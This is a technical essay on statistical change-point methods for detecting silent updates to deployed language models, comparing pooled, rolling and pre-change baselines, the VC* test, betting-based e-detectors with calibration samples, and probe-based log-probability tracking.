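A self-starting chart is similar to a rolling one. It begins with a handful of observations and updates its estimates after each new observation that raises no alarm. This avoids a long run-in, but if a change is too small to raise an alarm at once, the changed data starts to enter the baseline.

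*A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (Dette and Gösmann, 2018) compares two tests that use a frozen baseline with a third that does not. The first test compares the historical mean with the mean of all later observations. The second compares the historical mean with the mean of the observations after each candidate change point. The third, which the paper proposes, compares the mean of everything before each candidate with the mean of everything after it. One simulation used 50 historical observations of a single feature and 50 monitored ones, with a change at observation 75. For a shift of one standard deviation, the power of the three tests was 0.71, 0.84 and 0.95, respectively. The order was the same for all four types of time series tested, including ones with dependent observations.

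The first frozen test did worst because it averaged 24 unchanged observations together with the changed ones. The gap between the other two is harder to attribute to the baseline, because extending the baseline from 50 observations to 74 reduces the typical error of the comparison by only about 6%, and the tests also weight the candidates differently. Dette and Gösmann's own test is a hybrid that updates the mean for each candidate but estimates the variance only from the 50 historical observations. A language model operator could do the same with VC* if the initial period is long enough to estimate Σ.

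Rolling baselines are most useful when behaviour drifts. Suppose one feature is stable for 30 days and then rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day for 180 days, a total of 3.6 by day 210. The table shows how far day 210 appears to be from each baseline, ignoring random noise.

| Baseline | Mean of the baseline | Gap in true standard deviations | Gap in estimated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
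| Frozen (first 30 days) | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Everything before day 210 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Rolling (previous 30 days) | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A pooled baseline gives almost the same result as the second row. The last column differs from the one before it because drift also inflates the estimated standard deviation. The rolling gap stays at 0.3 however long the drift continues. The operator may prefer not to be alerted if the drift comes from users learning to write longer prompts, but if it comes from a provider gradually cutting the computing time per answer, the operator has missed a large loss of quality.

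A frozen baseline, by contrast, depends on which days the operator chooses. In the Claude Code logs, the week of 26 January had an unusually high ratio of reads to edits, so a baseline taken from that week would have made every later week look abnormal.

### The bias theorem

Let n0 be the number of observations before a change and n1 the number after it, so that n0 + n1 = T. Martin and colleagues' theorem gives the average error of the pooled estimates for a given shift β in the means and δ in the variances:

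- The pooled mean is off by (n1/T) β.
- The pooled covariance matrix is off by (n1/T) δI + [n0n1 / (T(T − 1))] ββᵀ.

To prove the first part, let ȳ0 be the average of the observations before the change and ȳ1 the average of those after it. The pooled mean is (n0ȳ0 + n1ȳ1)/T. Since ȳ0 has expected value μ and ȳ1 has expected value μ + β, the pooled mean has expected value μ + (n1/T)β.

For the second part, split the total variation around the pooled mean into the variation within each period and the gap between the periods:

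(y_1 − μ̂)(y_1 − μ̂)ᵀ + … + (y_T − μ̂)(y_T − μ̂)ᵀ = W0 + W1 + (n0n1/T) ddᵀ

Here W0 and W1 are the sums of squares and products within the two periods, each around its own average, and d = ȳ1 − ȳ0. The three terms have these averages:

- W0 averages (n0 − 1) Σ.
- W1 averages (n1 − 1)(Σ + δI).
- ddᵀ averages ββᵀ + Σ/n0 + (Σ + δI)/n1, because d is β plus the errors of the two averages.

Adding them up gives Σ a coefficient of (n0 − 1) + (n1 − 1) + n1/T + n0/T, which is T − 1. The coefficient of δI is (n1 − 1) + n0/T, which equals n1(T − 1)/T, and the coefficient of ββᵀ is n0n1/T. The pooled covariance matrix is this total divided by T − 1, which gives the theorem.

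The term in ββᵀ affects the correlations as well as the variances. Suppose an update shortens answers and raises the refusal rate. In the pooled data, short answers and frequent refusals then tend to occur on the same days, so the pooled matrix counts this combination as normal variation. A test that uses the matrix gives the combination less weight, even though the update caused it.

The size of the effect depends on when the change happened. With 30 observations, the coefficient of ββᵀ is 0.12 if four of them follow the change and 0.26 if half do. If a monitor detects changes within days, the coefficient stays near the lower figure, which is another reason to pool.

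### How much smaller the change looks

Suppose an operator has 30 days of data on 15 features, and the last four days come from a changed model. Let D² = βᵀΣ⁻¹β be the squared size of the shift as Hotelling's distance measures it, and assume that the variances have not changed. On average the four days lie (26/30)β from the pooled mean, and the pooled covariance matrix is Σ + cββᵀ, where c = n0n1/(T(T − 1)) = 0.12. Putting these expected values into Hotelling's formula gives

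pooled distance = (n0/T)² D² / (1 + cD²)

This is an approximation, because real estimates vary around their expected values. With a clean and exact baseline, the distance would be D².

| Size of the shift, D | Clean baseline, D² | Pooled, Hotelling | Pooled, VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The pooled Hotelling distance never exceeds about 6.3. This limit holds without the approximation, because the same algebra applies to the actual sample means and covariances. With a single feature, the average of the last four days is at most 2.5 pooled standard deviations from the pooled mean. A rule with a threshold of three standard deviations would therefore miss even a tenfold increase in answer length.

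Pooling also lowers the distances that occur by chance, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean less power. For Hotelling's test at one fixed candidate, the pooled distance always increases with the distance computed from the variation within the two periods, W0 + W1, so the two versions rank all possible data sets in the same order. If the operator sets each threshold to give the same rate of false alarms, for example by permutation, both versions raise exactly the same alarms. The bias does harm if the operator takes the threshold from a table that assumes μ and Σ are known.

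This defence of pooling fails for VC, because its scores use Σ⁻² where Hotelling's distance uses Σ⁻¹. The last column of the table shows the main term of its score for τ, sᵀΣ⁻²s, divided by n1² to put it on the same scale, for uncorrelated features with unit variance. The inflated covariance now enters twice, and the formula becomes

(n0/T)² D² / (1 + cD²)²

This rises to a peak of 1.6 when the shift is 2.9 standard deviations in total, then falls towards zero as the shift grows. On unchanged data, the same quantity has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so even the peak is only slightly larger than ordinary noise. By this calculation, a version of VC with a full covariance matrix could miss a drastic change that a user would notice at once. This is a stronger argument for VC*'s baseline than the bias theorem alone.

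The argument depends on the test estimating the correlations. If it sets them to zero, the off-diagonal entries of ββᵀ disappear, and a shift in one feature inflates only that feature's variance. This helps when the change is spread over many features, but not when it is concentrated in one. For example, a total shift of 5 spread evenly over 15 features is 1.3 standard deviations in each and inflates each variance by 20%. Hotelling's pooled distance is then 15.7 instead of 4.7, and VC's main term keeps growing until each feature has shifted by 2.9 standard deviations.

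### The price of leaving days out

Excluding the last four days makes the baseline noisier. For normal data, the inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from n observations is too large on average by a factor of

(n − 1) / (n − p − 2)

With 15 features, the average inflation factor is 2.78 for the 26 days before the change and 2.23 for all 30 days. The average is infinite for 17 days or fewer, and with 15 or fewer the matrix has no inverse. A properly set threshold allows for the average inflation but can't remove the random errors that cause it, which differ between data sets and hide real changes.

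The table below shows how much power Hotelling's test loses because of these errors. The figures are approximate and assume normal data with 15 features, a shift of total size 2, four days after the change, a 5% false-alarm rate, and an operator who tests only the true change point.

| Length of history | Σ known | Pooled | Pre-change-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 32% | 28% |
| 22 days | 60% | 18% | 11% |

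Pooling performs better in both rows. Its advantage is small with 30 days of data, where four extra days add little to a baseline of 26, and proportionally larger with 22 days. For a total shift of 5 and 30 days of data, both versions detect the change more than 98% of the time.

Having to estimate Σ at all causes a much bigger loss of power. With 15 features the matrix has 120 separate entries, and estimating them from 30 days halves the power whichever baseline the operator chooses. Setting the correlations to zero leaves only 15 variances to estimate. The inverse of each is then too large by a factor of 1.09 with 26 days and 1.07 with 30, so leaving out four days has almost no effect.

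### Tests that lose power as the change grows

Long before VC*, statisticians had found that pooled estimates can hide large changes. The standard T² chart for reviewing historical data pools all observations and then checks each one separately. In 1996 Sullivan and Woodall showed that this chart becomes less likely to signal as the shift in the mean gets larger. Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic*, add that when the shift comes near the middle of the data, the probability of a signal can fall below the false-alarm rate.

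For example, if one feature shifts by a very large amount halfway through 30 days, every day is about half the shift away from the pooled mean. That distance is 0.98 pooled standard deviations, so no day stands out. Without a shift, a few days would usually be further from the mean than that, and one might cross the limit by chance. Hotelling's test in Martin and colleagues' comparison also pools all the days and checks them one at a time, which may explain some of VC*'s lead over it.

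Economists encountered the same problem in tests on dependent data. These tests divide by the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus the covariances between observations at different times. A shift in the mean inflates both parts, because neighbouring days on the same side of the change deviate from the pooled mean in the same direction. If a very large shift affects the last four of 30 otherwise independent days, the estimated correlation between consecutive days is 0.74.

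Vogelsang (1998), in *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean*, traced the loss of power in such tests to estimating the variance as if the mean were constant. Crainiceanu and Vogelsang, in *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice*, showed that the loss arises naturally, in the CUSUM test among others, when the analyst assumes a stable mean and chooses the number of time lags from the data. A shift makes the data look strongly dependent, so the procedure adds more lags, which inflate the variance estimate further. *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power* gives the same explanation for the loss and proposes estimating the variance from the residuals of a flexible curve that can follow a change in the mean.

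An operator of a language model could easily make this mistake when fitting a time-series model to dependent logs. A simple time-series model fitted to all 30 days in the example predicts each day's deviation as 0.74 times the previous day's. So from the second changed day onward, only about a quarter of the shift remains in the prediction errors.

Self-normalisation avoids estimating the long-run variance. It divides the test statistic by a quantity that is computed from the same data and contains the same unknown variance, so the variance cancels. *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (2025) reports that when Shao adapted the method to change points in 2010, its power fell for large shifts, because the divisor was computed without allowing for the change point and grew along with the numerator. Shao and Zhang solved this in the same year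 by computing the divisor separately on each side of the candidate change point. Like VC*, their version stops the change from inflating the measure of normal variation.

Shao and Zhang's test loses a great deal of power when the change comes very early or very late, because one side then has few observations, according to *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* (2021). This matters for live monitoring, where the change to be detected is almost always late. In Dette and Gösmann's sequential simulations, self-normalisation also reduced power substantially, although it kept the false-alarm rate closer to its target when observations were dependent. *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity* (2026) points out that the variance no longer cancels in the standard self-normalised CUSUM if it changes over time.

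### VC* against VC

Martin and colleagues compared the two tests in a simulation with 15 features. Each series lasted 6 to 30 days, and the change always came just before the last four days. The correlation between every pair of features was 0, 0.5 or 0.8. They set the size of the change so that VC* had 80% power with 20 days of uncorrelated data.

| Correlation | Change in means | Change in variances |
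|---|---|---|
| 0 | VC* and VC similar | VC better in short series, similar from day 21 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | VC* better | VC* better |

VC probably wins in short series because it uses more data. In a 6-day series, VC* estimates 15 variances from only two days. VC uses all six days, and although four of them come after the change, a biased estimate from six days can be better than an unbiased one from two. The daily procedure that Martin and colleagues ran on patients requires at least seven baseline days, so it avoids the most extreme cases. Until about the end of the third week, though, the simulation results favour VC for detecting a model that has become more erratic, if the model's features are nearly independent.

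VC* did better throughout when features were correlated, as they usually are in real logs. The bias theorem alone does not explain why. Both tests set all correlations to zero, so the bias could affect them only through the means and variances, where it is the same whatever the correlations are. Both tests were also weak in this setting, with much less power than when features were independent.

The simulation leaves open a more important question, which is how VC* compares with VC when the tests use estimated correlations between features. Both tests ignored correlations, so neither had to estimate a full covariance matrix. This removed most of the extra noise expected to hurt VC* and most of the bias expected to hurt VC. On the patients' data, Martin and colleagues often let the test use estimated correlations once there were at least as many days as features. An operator who wants to detect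 unusual combinations of features would also have to use estimated correlations, and no published comparison of VC* with VC covers that case.

Related evidence in Steland's *Testing and Estimating Change-Points in the Covariance Matrix* (2019) is less favourable to excluding data. Steland tested for changes in the covariance matrix, not the means, and compared estimating the variance of his test statistic from a separate learning sample of 500 observations, from observations up to the estimated change point, and from the full sample. The table gives the share of series with 100 observations and 100 features in which his unweighted test reported a change.

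| Source of the variance estimate | Change after 25 | Change after 50 | Change after 75 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning sample | 34% | 75% | 46% | 6% |
| Up to the estimated change | 88% | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| Full sample | 87% | 92% | 30% | 2% |

Stopping at the estimated change made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because Steland extended the stopped sample 15% past the estimated change point to avoid having too few observations, which left some changed data in it. He also proves that a variance estimate that includes data from after the true change converges to a mixture of the old and new variances.

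Such a mixture can make a test more or less sensitive. In Martin and colleagues' model, an update that makes answers more uniform has a negative δ, which makes the pooled variances too small and deviations in the mean look larger than they are. A similar effect may explain why the full sample did so much better than the learning sample when most observations came after the change. For late changes, which matter most in monitoring, the learning sample was ahead by 46% to 30%, partly because it had a higher false-alarm rate.

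### Using every day without absorbing the shift

Some estimates of variation use all the data but respond only weakly to a shift. Sullivan and Woodall recommended one that uses the differences between successive observations. Williams and colleagues define it as the sum of (y_{t+1} − y_t)(y_{t+1} − y_t)ᵀ over all neighbouring pairs, divided by 2(T − 1). After a single shift in the means, only one of the T − 1 differences contains β, so the bias is ββᵀ/(2(T − 1)). For 30 days that is 0.017ββᵀ, about a seventh of the pooled bias when four days have changed. In the earlier example with a shift of 5, the Hotelling distance rises from 4.7 with the pooled estimate to 13.1 with this one.

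Using differences also makes the estimate noisier, because neighbouring differences share observations and carry overlapping information. Williams and colleagues quote an approximation from Sullivan and Woodall that 30 days of differences give about as much information as 21 days used in the ordinary way. The pre-change-only baseline in the example has 26 days, so with 15 features the difference-based estimate would be noisier than one that leaves out the last four days. The difference-based estimate suits a monitor with few features or one that sets the correlations to zero.

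In *Equivariant Variance Estimation for Multiple Change-point Model*, Hao, Niu and Xiao (2021) remove the remaining bias for a single feature. They treat the series as a circle, so that the last day is next to the first. The average squared difference between neighbouring days is then twice the variance plus a contribution from the jumps in the mean. The average for days two apart has the same variance term but twice the contribution from the jumps. Doubling the first average and subtracting the second therefore cancels the jumps and leaves twice the variance.

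For normally distributed data with no change, this simplest version has 3.5 times the sampling variance of an estimate that uses the true mean. Using gaps of up to four days reduces the ratio to 1.75. The longest gap can't exceed the shortest stretch between changes, so with only two changed days an operator would have to use the noisier version.

Both methods assume that the noise level stays constant. If an update changes the variances, difference-based estimates absorb almost as much of the new variance as pooled ones do (0.12δ for successive differences and 0.13δ for pooling in the 30-day example). Both methods also assume that days are independent. If one day tends to resemble the next, the differences are too small and the methods underestimate the variance.

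### When the pre-change days are not clean

VC* removes the bias only if every day before the candidate comes from the old model. If some of those days come from the new model, the bias theorem also applies to VC*'s baseline, with k − 1 in place of T. Once the true change point has left the seven-day search window, every candidate's baseline includes days from the new model.

Suppose the model changes on day 27 and VC* has not raised an alarm by day 38. The oldest candidate is now day 31, so its baseline has 30 days, the last four of which come from the changed model, as in the pooled example. VC* therefore has the same bias that VC had four days after the change. It has eight days of evidence instead of four, but the contamination now increases every day.

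A staged release contaminates the baseline even sooner. Anthropic's change to hide the model's reasoning, for example, spread gradually between 5 and 12 March. If the candidate is 12 March, the baseline includes a week of partly changed days. If it is 5 March, the baseline is clean, but the period after the candidate includes several days when little had changed yet. An operator could keep a week-long release out of the baseline by ending the baseline a week before the candidate, but this would leave out seven more days of data.

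Later observations can also enter through data preparation. Martin and colleagues fit their weekday regression to a patient's whole series, so the fitted effects absorb part of any change. If the last four of 28 days have shifted, an ordinary regression would reduce the gap between the changed and unchanged days by an eighth. Their penalty on large weekday effects reduces this loss. A live monitor could avoid it by estimating the weekday effects from the baseline alone, although a short baseline may contain only one or two of each weekday.

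With gradual drift, there is no clean period. Each day differs slightly from the one before, so any candidate change point is arbitrary, and the days before it already contain part of the drift. VC* can still raise an alarm if the drift is fast enough, but the date it reports has little meaning. To catch slower drift, an operator could add a second chart with a frozen baseline and check it once a month, using averages over the whole month.

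## Testing against a calibration sample without estimating a covariance

With only a few weeks of data, the covariance matrix is the weak part of VC*'s baseline. Another family of methods also defines normal behaviour by pre-change data alone, but its alarm rule needs neither a covariance matrix nor normally distributed data. These methods reduce each observation to one score, bet that the score will be higher than normal, and raise an alarm once the total winnings are large enough. The only baseline information they need is the average score under normal behaviour.

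### The frozen clean sample

The operator can learn that average from a calibration sample, a frozen baseline set aside before monitoring starts. The form used here comes from econometrics. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) explains that if analysts rerun a test designed for one data set whenever new data arrive, it will eventually report a break that never happened. The paper proposes two monitoring procedures that avoid this.

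Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020), in *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*, describe the framework that grew out of that paper. The analyst starts with m observations from a stable period, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm approaches a chosen level α as m grows. This is stricter than requiring a minimum average run length, which allows a false alarm eventually. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the sample is free of change. Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020), in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*, describe their calibration period as known, "or at least assumed", to be free of change, and an operator of a language model will usually have to assume it.

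### Betting that something has changed

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) reviews the theory of testing by betting, which treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. A monitoring program starts with one unit of play money. Before each observation, it chooses a stake λ and a scoring function that should give higher values after a change than before. When the observation arrives, the program multiplies its wealth by 1 + λr, where r is the observation's score minus the average score under normal behaviour.

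Suppose the score is 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't, the normal refusal rate is 10%, and λ is 0.5. A refusal has a return of 0.9 and multiplies the wealth by 1.45. Any other answer has a return of −0.1 and multiplies it by 0.95. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the wealth stays the same on average. Changing the stakes or stopping while ahead doesn't change this average, because each bet is fair whatever came before it. If the refusal rate rises to 30%, the average multiplier is 1.10 and the wealth starts to grow.

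The program must choose its score and place its bet before it sees the next answer. Otherwise it could always pick a score on which that answer did well, and its wealth would grow even if the model had not changed. Within this constraint, it can use all past data to choose the next bet, and it can change the score at every step.

The stake affects how quickly the test detects a change, but not whether the bet is fair. It must be small enough that the wealth can never go negative. In the example, wealth typically grows by about 8% per interaction after the change with a stake of 0.5, and by 17% with the best possible stake, 2.2. The smaller stake therefore roughly doubles the detection delay.

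### A new bet at every observation

A single bet that starts on the first day is slow to detect a late change. Before the change, its average wealth stays at 1, but only because wealth grows very large in a few runs. In the refusal example, a typical run has about 1% of its starting wealth left after 500 unchanged interactions, and it must regain the rest before it can raise an alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, get round this by starting a new bet, with one new unit, at every observation. The e-detector M is the total wealth of all the bets. Since they all use the same score and stake, one line of arithmetic updates them together:

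M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), with M_0 = 0

The 1 in the first bracket is the money for the newest bet. The program raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α.

The guarantee holds because each observation adds one unit of new money and the bets are fair. If nothing has changed, the average of M at the alarm therefore can't exceed the average number of units added, which is the average run length. M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the average run length is at least 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 thus guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms, without simulation or permutation.

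In the following example, a second model scores each answer's evasiveness from 0 to 1. The normal average is 0.3, the stake is 0.5, and the deployed model changes at observation 3.

| Observation | Score | r | 1 + 0.5r | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 3 (change) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6.20 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.72 |

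If the model had not changed, M would average 5 after five observations, so 9.72 is only mild evidence of a change. If every later score is 0.9, M passes 100 at observation 13, the eleventh from the changed model.

Shin and colleagues also describe a version, similar to a CUSUM, that tracks the wealth of the single most successful bet instead of the total. They recommend the total because, at the same threshold, it never raises an alarm later.

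An e-detector also limits early false alarms, which a long average run length alone does not. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b, where b is the threshold. For example, a threshold of 1,000 limits this probability to at most 3% in the first 30 observations.

All of this requires the normal average, which an operator rarely knows. An operator can set a limit on the average instead. Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in games of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, and defined poor form as an average of −1 or below. Their e-detector reported an improvement in the 2014–15 season. They did not need past games to set the threshold, and the games did not have to be independent. An operator could use a rule such as "at most 5% refusals", but would then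 miss a rise from 1% to 4%.

The method in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) requires neither a limit nor a calibration sample. It runs an e-detector for every possible normal average and raises an alarm only when all of them have passed the threshold. One of these e-detectors has the correct average, so the guarantee is exact. The drawback is that the data must rule out every constant average, which takes a long unchanged history. If the change comes early, an average close to the new behaviour still fits most of the data. The paper's results on detection delay therefore assume that the change comes late.

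### Learning what to bet on

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, published in October 2026, estimate the normal average from a calibration sample. If z_1, …, z_m are the calibration points and f_t is the score for step t, the return is

r_t = f_t(x_t) − [f_t(z_1) + … + f_t(z_m)] / m

The program learns the score as it goes. At each step it does the following:

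1. It turns every past observation in the stream into a list of numbers.
2. It finds the point in the stream where the averages before and after differ most, and treats it as a provisional change point.
3. It trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the observations after that point from those before it. The classifier's output is the new score.
4. When the next observation arrives, it computes the return and updates M.

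If nothing has changed, the provisional change point is arbitrary, so the classifier fits noise and the returns average roughly zero. After a real change, the classifier gradually learns the difference and scores new observations higher than the calibration points.

Steps 1 to 3 do not use the calibration points. If the classifier were trained on them as examples of "before", it would fit their peculiarities and give them lower scores than other normal observations. Suppose it gave the calibration points an average score of 0.1 and new normal observations an average of 0.3. The returns would then average 0.2 even without a change, and at a stake of 0.5 the expected M would pass 1,000 at the 48th observation. The risk is serious because Zhou and colleagues describe each text by 384 numbers, and a classifier with that many inputs can fit 30 points perfectly.

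Even with this precaution, the calibration average is only an estimate, so the bets are not exactly fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows. Their proof bounds the total unfairness by a constant times the run length times the largest error in any calibration average, and this product has to shrink to zero. The theorem requires independent observations, a calibration sample independent of the stream, and bounded scores from a family of functions simple enough for all their calibration averages to converge together. It gives no rate of convergence, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether 30 points are enough.

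### Are 30 calibration points enough?

Zhou and colleagues addressed this by simulating unchanged data, using calibration samples of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 points and 2,000 streams per setting. The average run length was above its target in every setting except a sample of 10 with a target of 10,000. They therefore chose a calibration sample of m = 30 for their experiments.

However, each simulated stream had its own calibration sample, and the results average over all of them, whereas an operator has only one. In one simulation the scores followed a fixed distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 calibration points has a standard error of 0.04. In an approximate calculation with a stake of 0.5 and a threshold of 1,000, the average run length is about 180 if the calibration average is 0.04 too low, and in the hundreds of thousands if it is 0.04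 too high. The very long runs dominate the overall average, which would explain why Zhou and colleagues found this setting extremely conservative. Yet about one operator in six would get a calibration average at least 0.04 too low. With 1,000 calibration points, an average that is one standard error too low still reduces the run length to about 600.

The problem should be smaller when the program keeps learning new scores, because the calibration error differs from one score to the next and partly cancels out. In the simulations with learned scores, the average run lengths were much closer to the target. With a threshold of 300 and 30 calibration points, false alarms came at about the same times as with a perfectly known average. With smaller calibration samples, some came earlier.

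Control-chart researchers have argued for years about whether the overall average run length is the right measure. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimating the mean substantially changed the run length of a CUSUM even with 1,000 past observations. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes a longer average run length together with more early false alarms. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) takes the opposing view for self-starting charts, arguing that the overall average is the right measure if every restart uses a new clean sample. That argument would apply to an operator who drew new calibration points after every alarm, but not to one who dismissed a false alarm and kept using the old points.

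Gandy and Kvaløy resample the past data many times, see how much the required threshold varies, and choose one that gives the desired run length with, for example, 90% probability. They found that this lengthened the detection delay only modestly. Zhou and colleagues make no such correction. An operator with plenty of logs can use a larger sample instead. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements if a chart has to meet a firm run-length guarantee, and that chart estimates only three quantities.

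Using new reference points at every step would be better still. Zhou and colleagues simulate this with 10 new points per step. If the points are independent normal observations that the classifier has never seen, each return averages exactly zero, so the guarantee no longer depends on m being large. But an operator who monitored 200 interactions a day would use up 2,000 archived ones every day.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

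Zhou and colleagues tested three monitors that learn their scores, each from a different description of the data. The first used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts or images get similar lists. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which represents an embedding as a few active features. For the third, a language model (gpt-4.1-mini) proposed yes/no questions about the data, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and answered them for each observation. A fourth monitor, the ensemble, averaged the e-detectors of the first and third.

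The comparison monitors were related betting tests, each with a score fixed in advance. One measured similarity to a written description of the true change, and another was an oracle that used the actual difference between the old and new data. All the monitors had 30 calibration points.

| Data | Change | Fastest apart from the oracle | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rises from 0.52 to 0.88 | Yes/no questions | Ensemble |
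| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 0.17 to 0.64 | Ensemble | Yes/no questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 0.30 to 0.95 | Ensemble | Yes/no questions, others close behind |
| Notes by an AI scribe | Vendor's model update | Ensemble and embeddings | Yes/no questions and sparse autoencoder |

The shares roughly indicate how long detection takes. At a stake of 0.5, a monitor given the right question and the exact normal share would need about 25 reviews to raise M from zero to a threshold of 300. It would need about 21 photographs for yellow bills and about 16 for white crowns. A learning monitor also has to find the question. On the reviews, the yes/no monitor was only slightly slower than the oracle. The monitor given a written description of the change was slow even though the description was correct, so embedding a sentence about an expected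 change is not a reliable way to look for it.

The scribe is the closest of the three to a silent update. It drafts clinical notes for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Its vendor updated the underlying model on 25 February 2026, and gave the date but no details of the change. Each observation is the set of edits a rheumatologist made to one draft. Zhou and colleagues had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the learning monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones.

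The yes/no questions also showed what had changed. Of the 72 questions in use at the end of 18 streams, 46 were about unnecessary content in the drafts or its removal. On average, the answer to these was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists reported that the new drafts had less unnecessary information. The hospital's AI team found the questions more useful than the other monitors' output, even though embeddings gave faster alarms. The questions cost more, at a median of $13.59 for a stream of 250 notes.

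These results are encouraging, but the scribe experiment covers one update in one department. Each test stream used 150 of the same 190 post-update notes, so the repeated runs are not independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues drew the notes at random from the two periods, which removed any drift or dependence within each period that a live monitor would face. They measured false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs but not on unchanged scribe notes, and only for monitors without a language model. They argue that the yes/no monitor must also control false alarms because it follows the same betting rules.

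### Compared with VC*

Both methods compare new observations with pre-change data only. VC*'s baseline grows with the number of features, while the betting method uses a single average regardless of that number. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average over 30 points is at most about 0.09.

Relationships between features still matter to the betting method, because the classifier has to find the combination that changed. Zhou and colleagues estimate how the features vary together so that they can remove correlations before looking for the provisional change point. A bad estimate leads to a poor bet, which reduces power but doesn't change the average return under normal behaviour. In VC*, by contrast, an error in Σ enters the test statistic directly, and the permutation threshold has to compensate for it.

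The frozen calibration sample also removes the time limit that VC*'s seven-day search window imposes. The sample contains no post-update data however long the change goes unnoticed, so M can keep growing as long as the score separates new observations from old ones.

VC* is better suited to daily averages, where it can raise an alarm on the second day. The change-point step in Zhou and colleagues' program requires at least 10 observations on each side, so it cannot isolate a new pattern until 10 observations after the change. Because scores are bounded, M can grow by at most half in one step at a stake of 0.5, apart from the new money, and needs at least nine steps to get from zero to 100, however drastic the change is. With one observation per day, both delays are longer than the five days for which Anthropic's length limit was live. An operator would also need 30 days for calibration and,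 with the settings used for the reviews, another 30 before the first bet.

If each of 2,000 daily interactions is an observation, these delays shrink to minutes. The dependence between records that Xie describes then becomes the main difficulty. Suppose one user sends 40 requests in a row about the same spreadsheet. After the first 10 or so, the classifier can learn to recognise spreadsheets and then win its bets on the rest, even though the model hasn't changed. An operator could reduce this effect by monitoring one randomly chosen interaction per conversation and by spreading the calibration sample over several weeks to cover every weekday and many users.

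Zhou and colleagues did not include VC* in their comparison, so the choice between the two methods must be based on these properties rather than on a direct test. Betting does not require users' traffic. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies it to answers that an auditor collects from a model.

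## Sending fixed test prompts instead of reading the logs

Users ask for different things from one week to the next, so a shift in logged behaviour may come from the users rather than the model. An operator who collects answers specifically for monitoring can rule this out by repeatedly sending a fixed prompt, called a probe. If the answers to the probe change, something has changed on the provider's side.

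Probes also remove much of the noise. Suppose answer lengths in the logs have a standard deviation of 200 words, mostly because requests differ, while answers to a single probe have a standard deviation of 40. Suppose also that an update shortens every answer by 10 words. To detect this with 80% power at a 5% significance level, the operator needs about 6,300 logged answers from each side of the change, but only about 250 probe answers from each side. The operator can buy 250 answers within minutes. On this view, logged traffic is the wrong data for finding a silent update. The main drawback of probes is the price of the requests, which recent methods are designed to lower.

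### Reading the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare them between two periods:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
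2. Repeat this several times in each period, because the values fluctuate slightly with the load on the server and the hardware it uses.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
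5. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large.

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.7 to −0.9 and another's from −1.2 to −0.8, S is 0.3.

A single letter is enough for a test prompt because most updates change weights throughout the model, which shifts its response to almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

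Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. The table compares their method with two others. AUC is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
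| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
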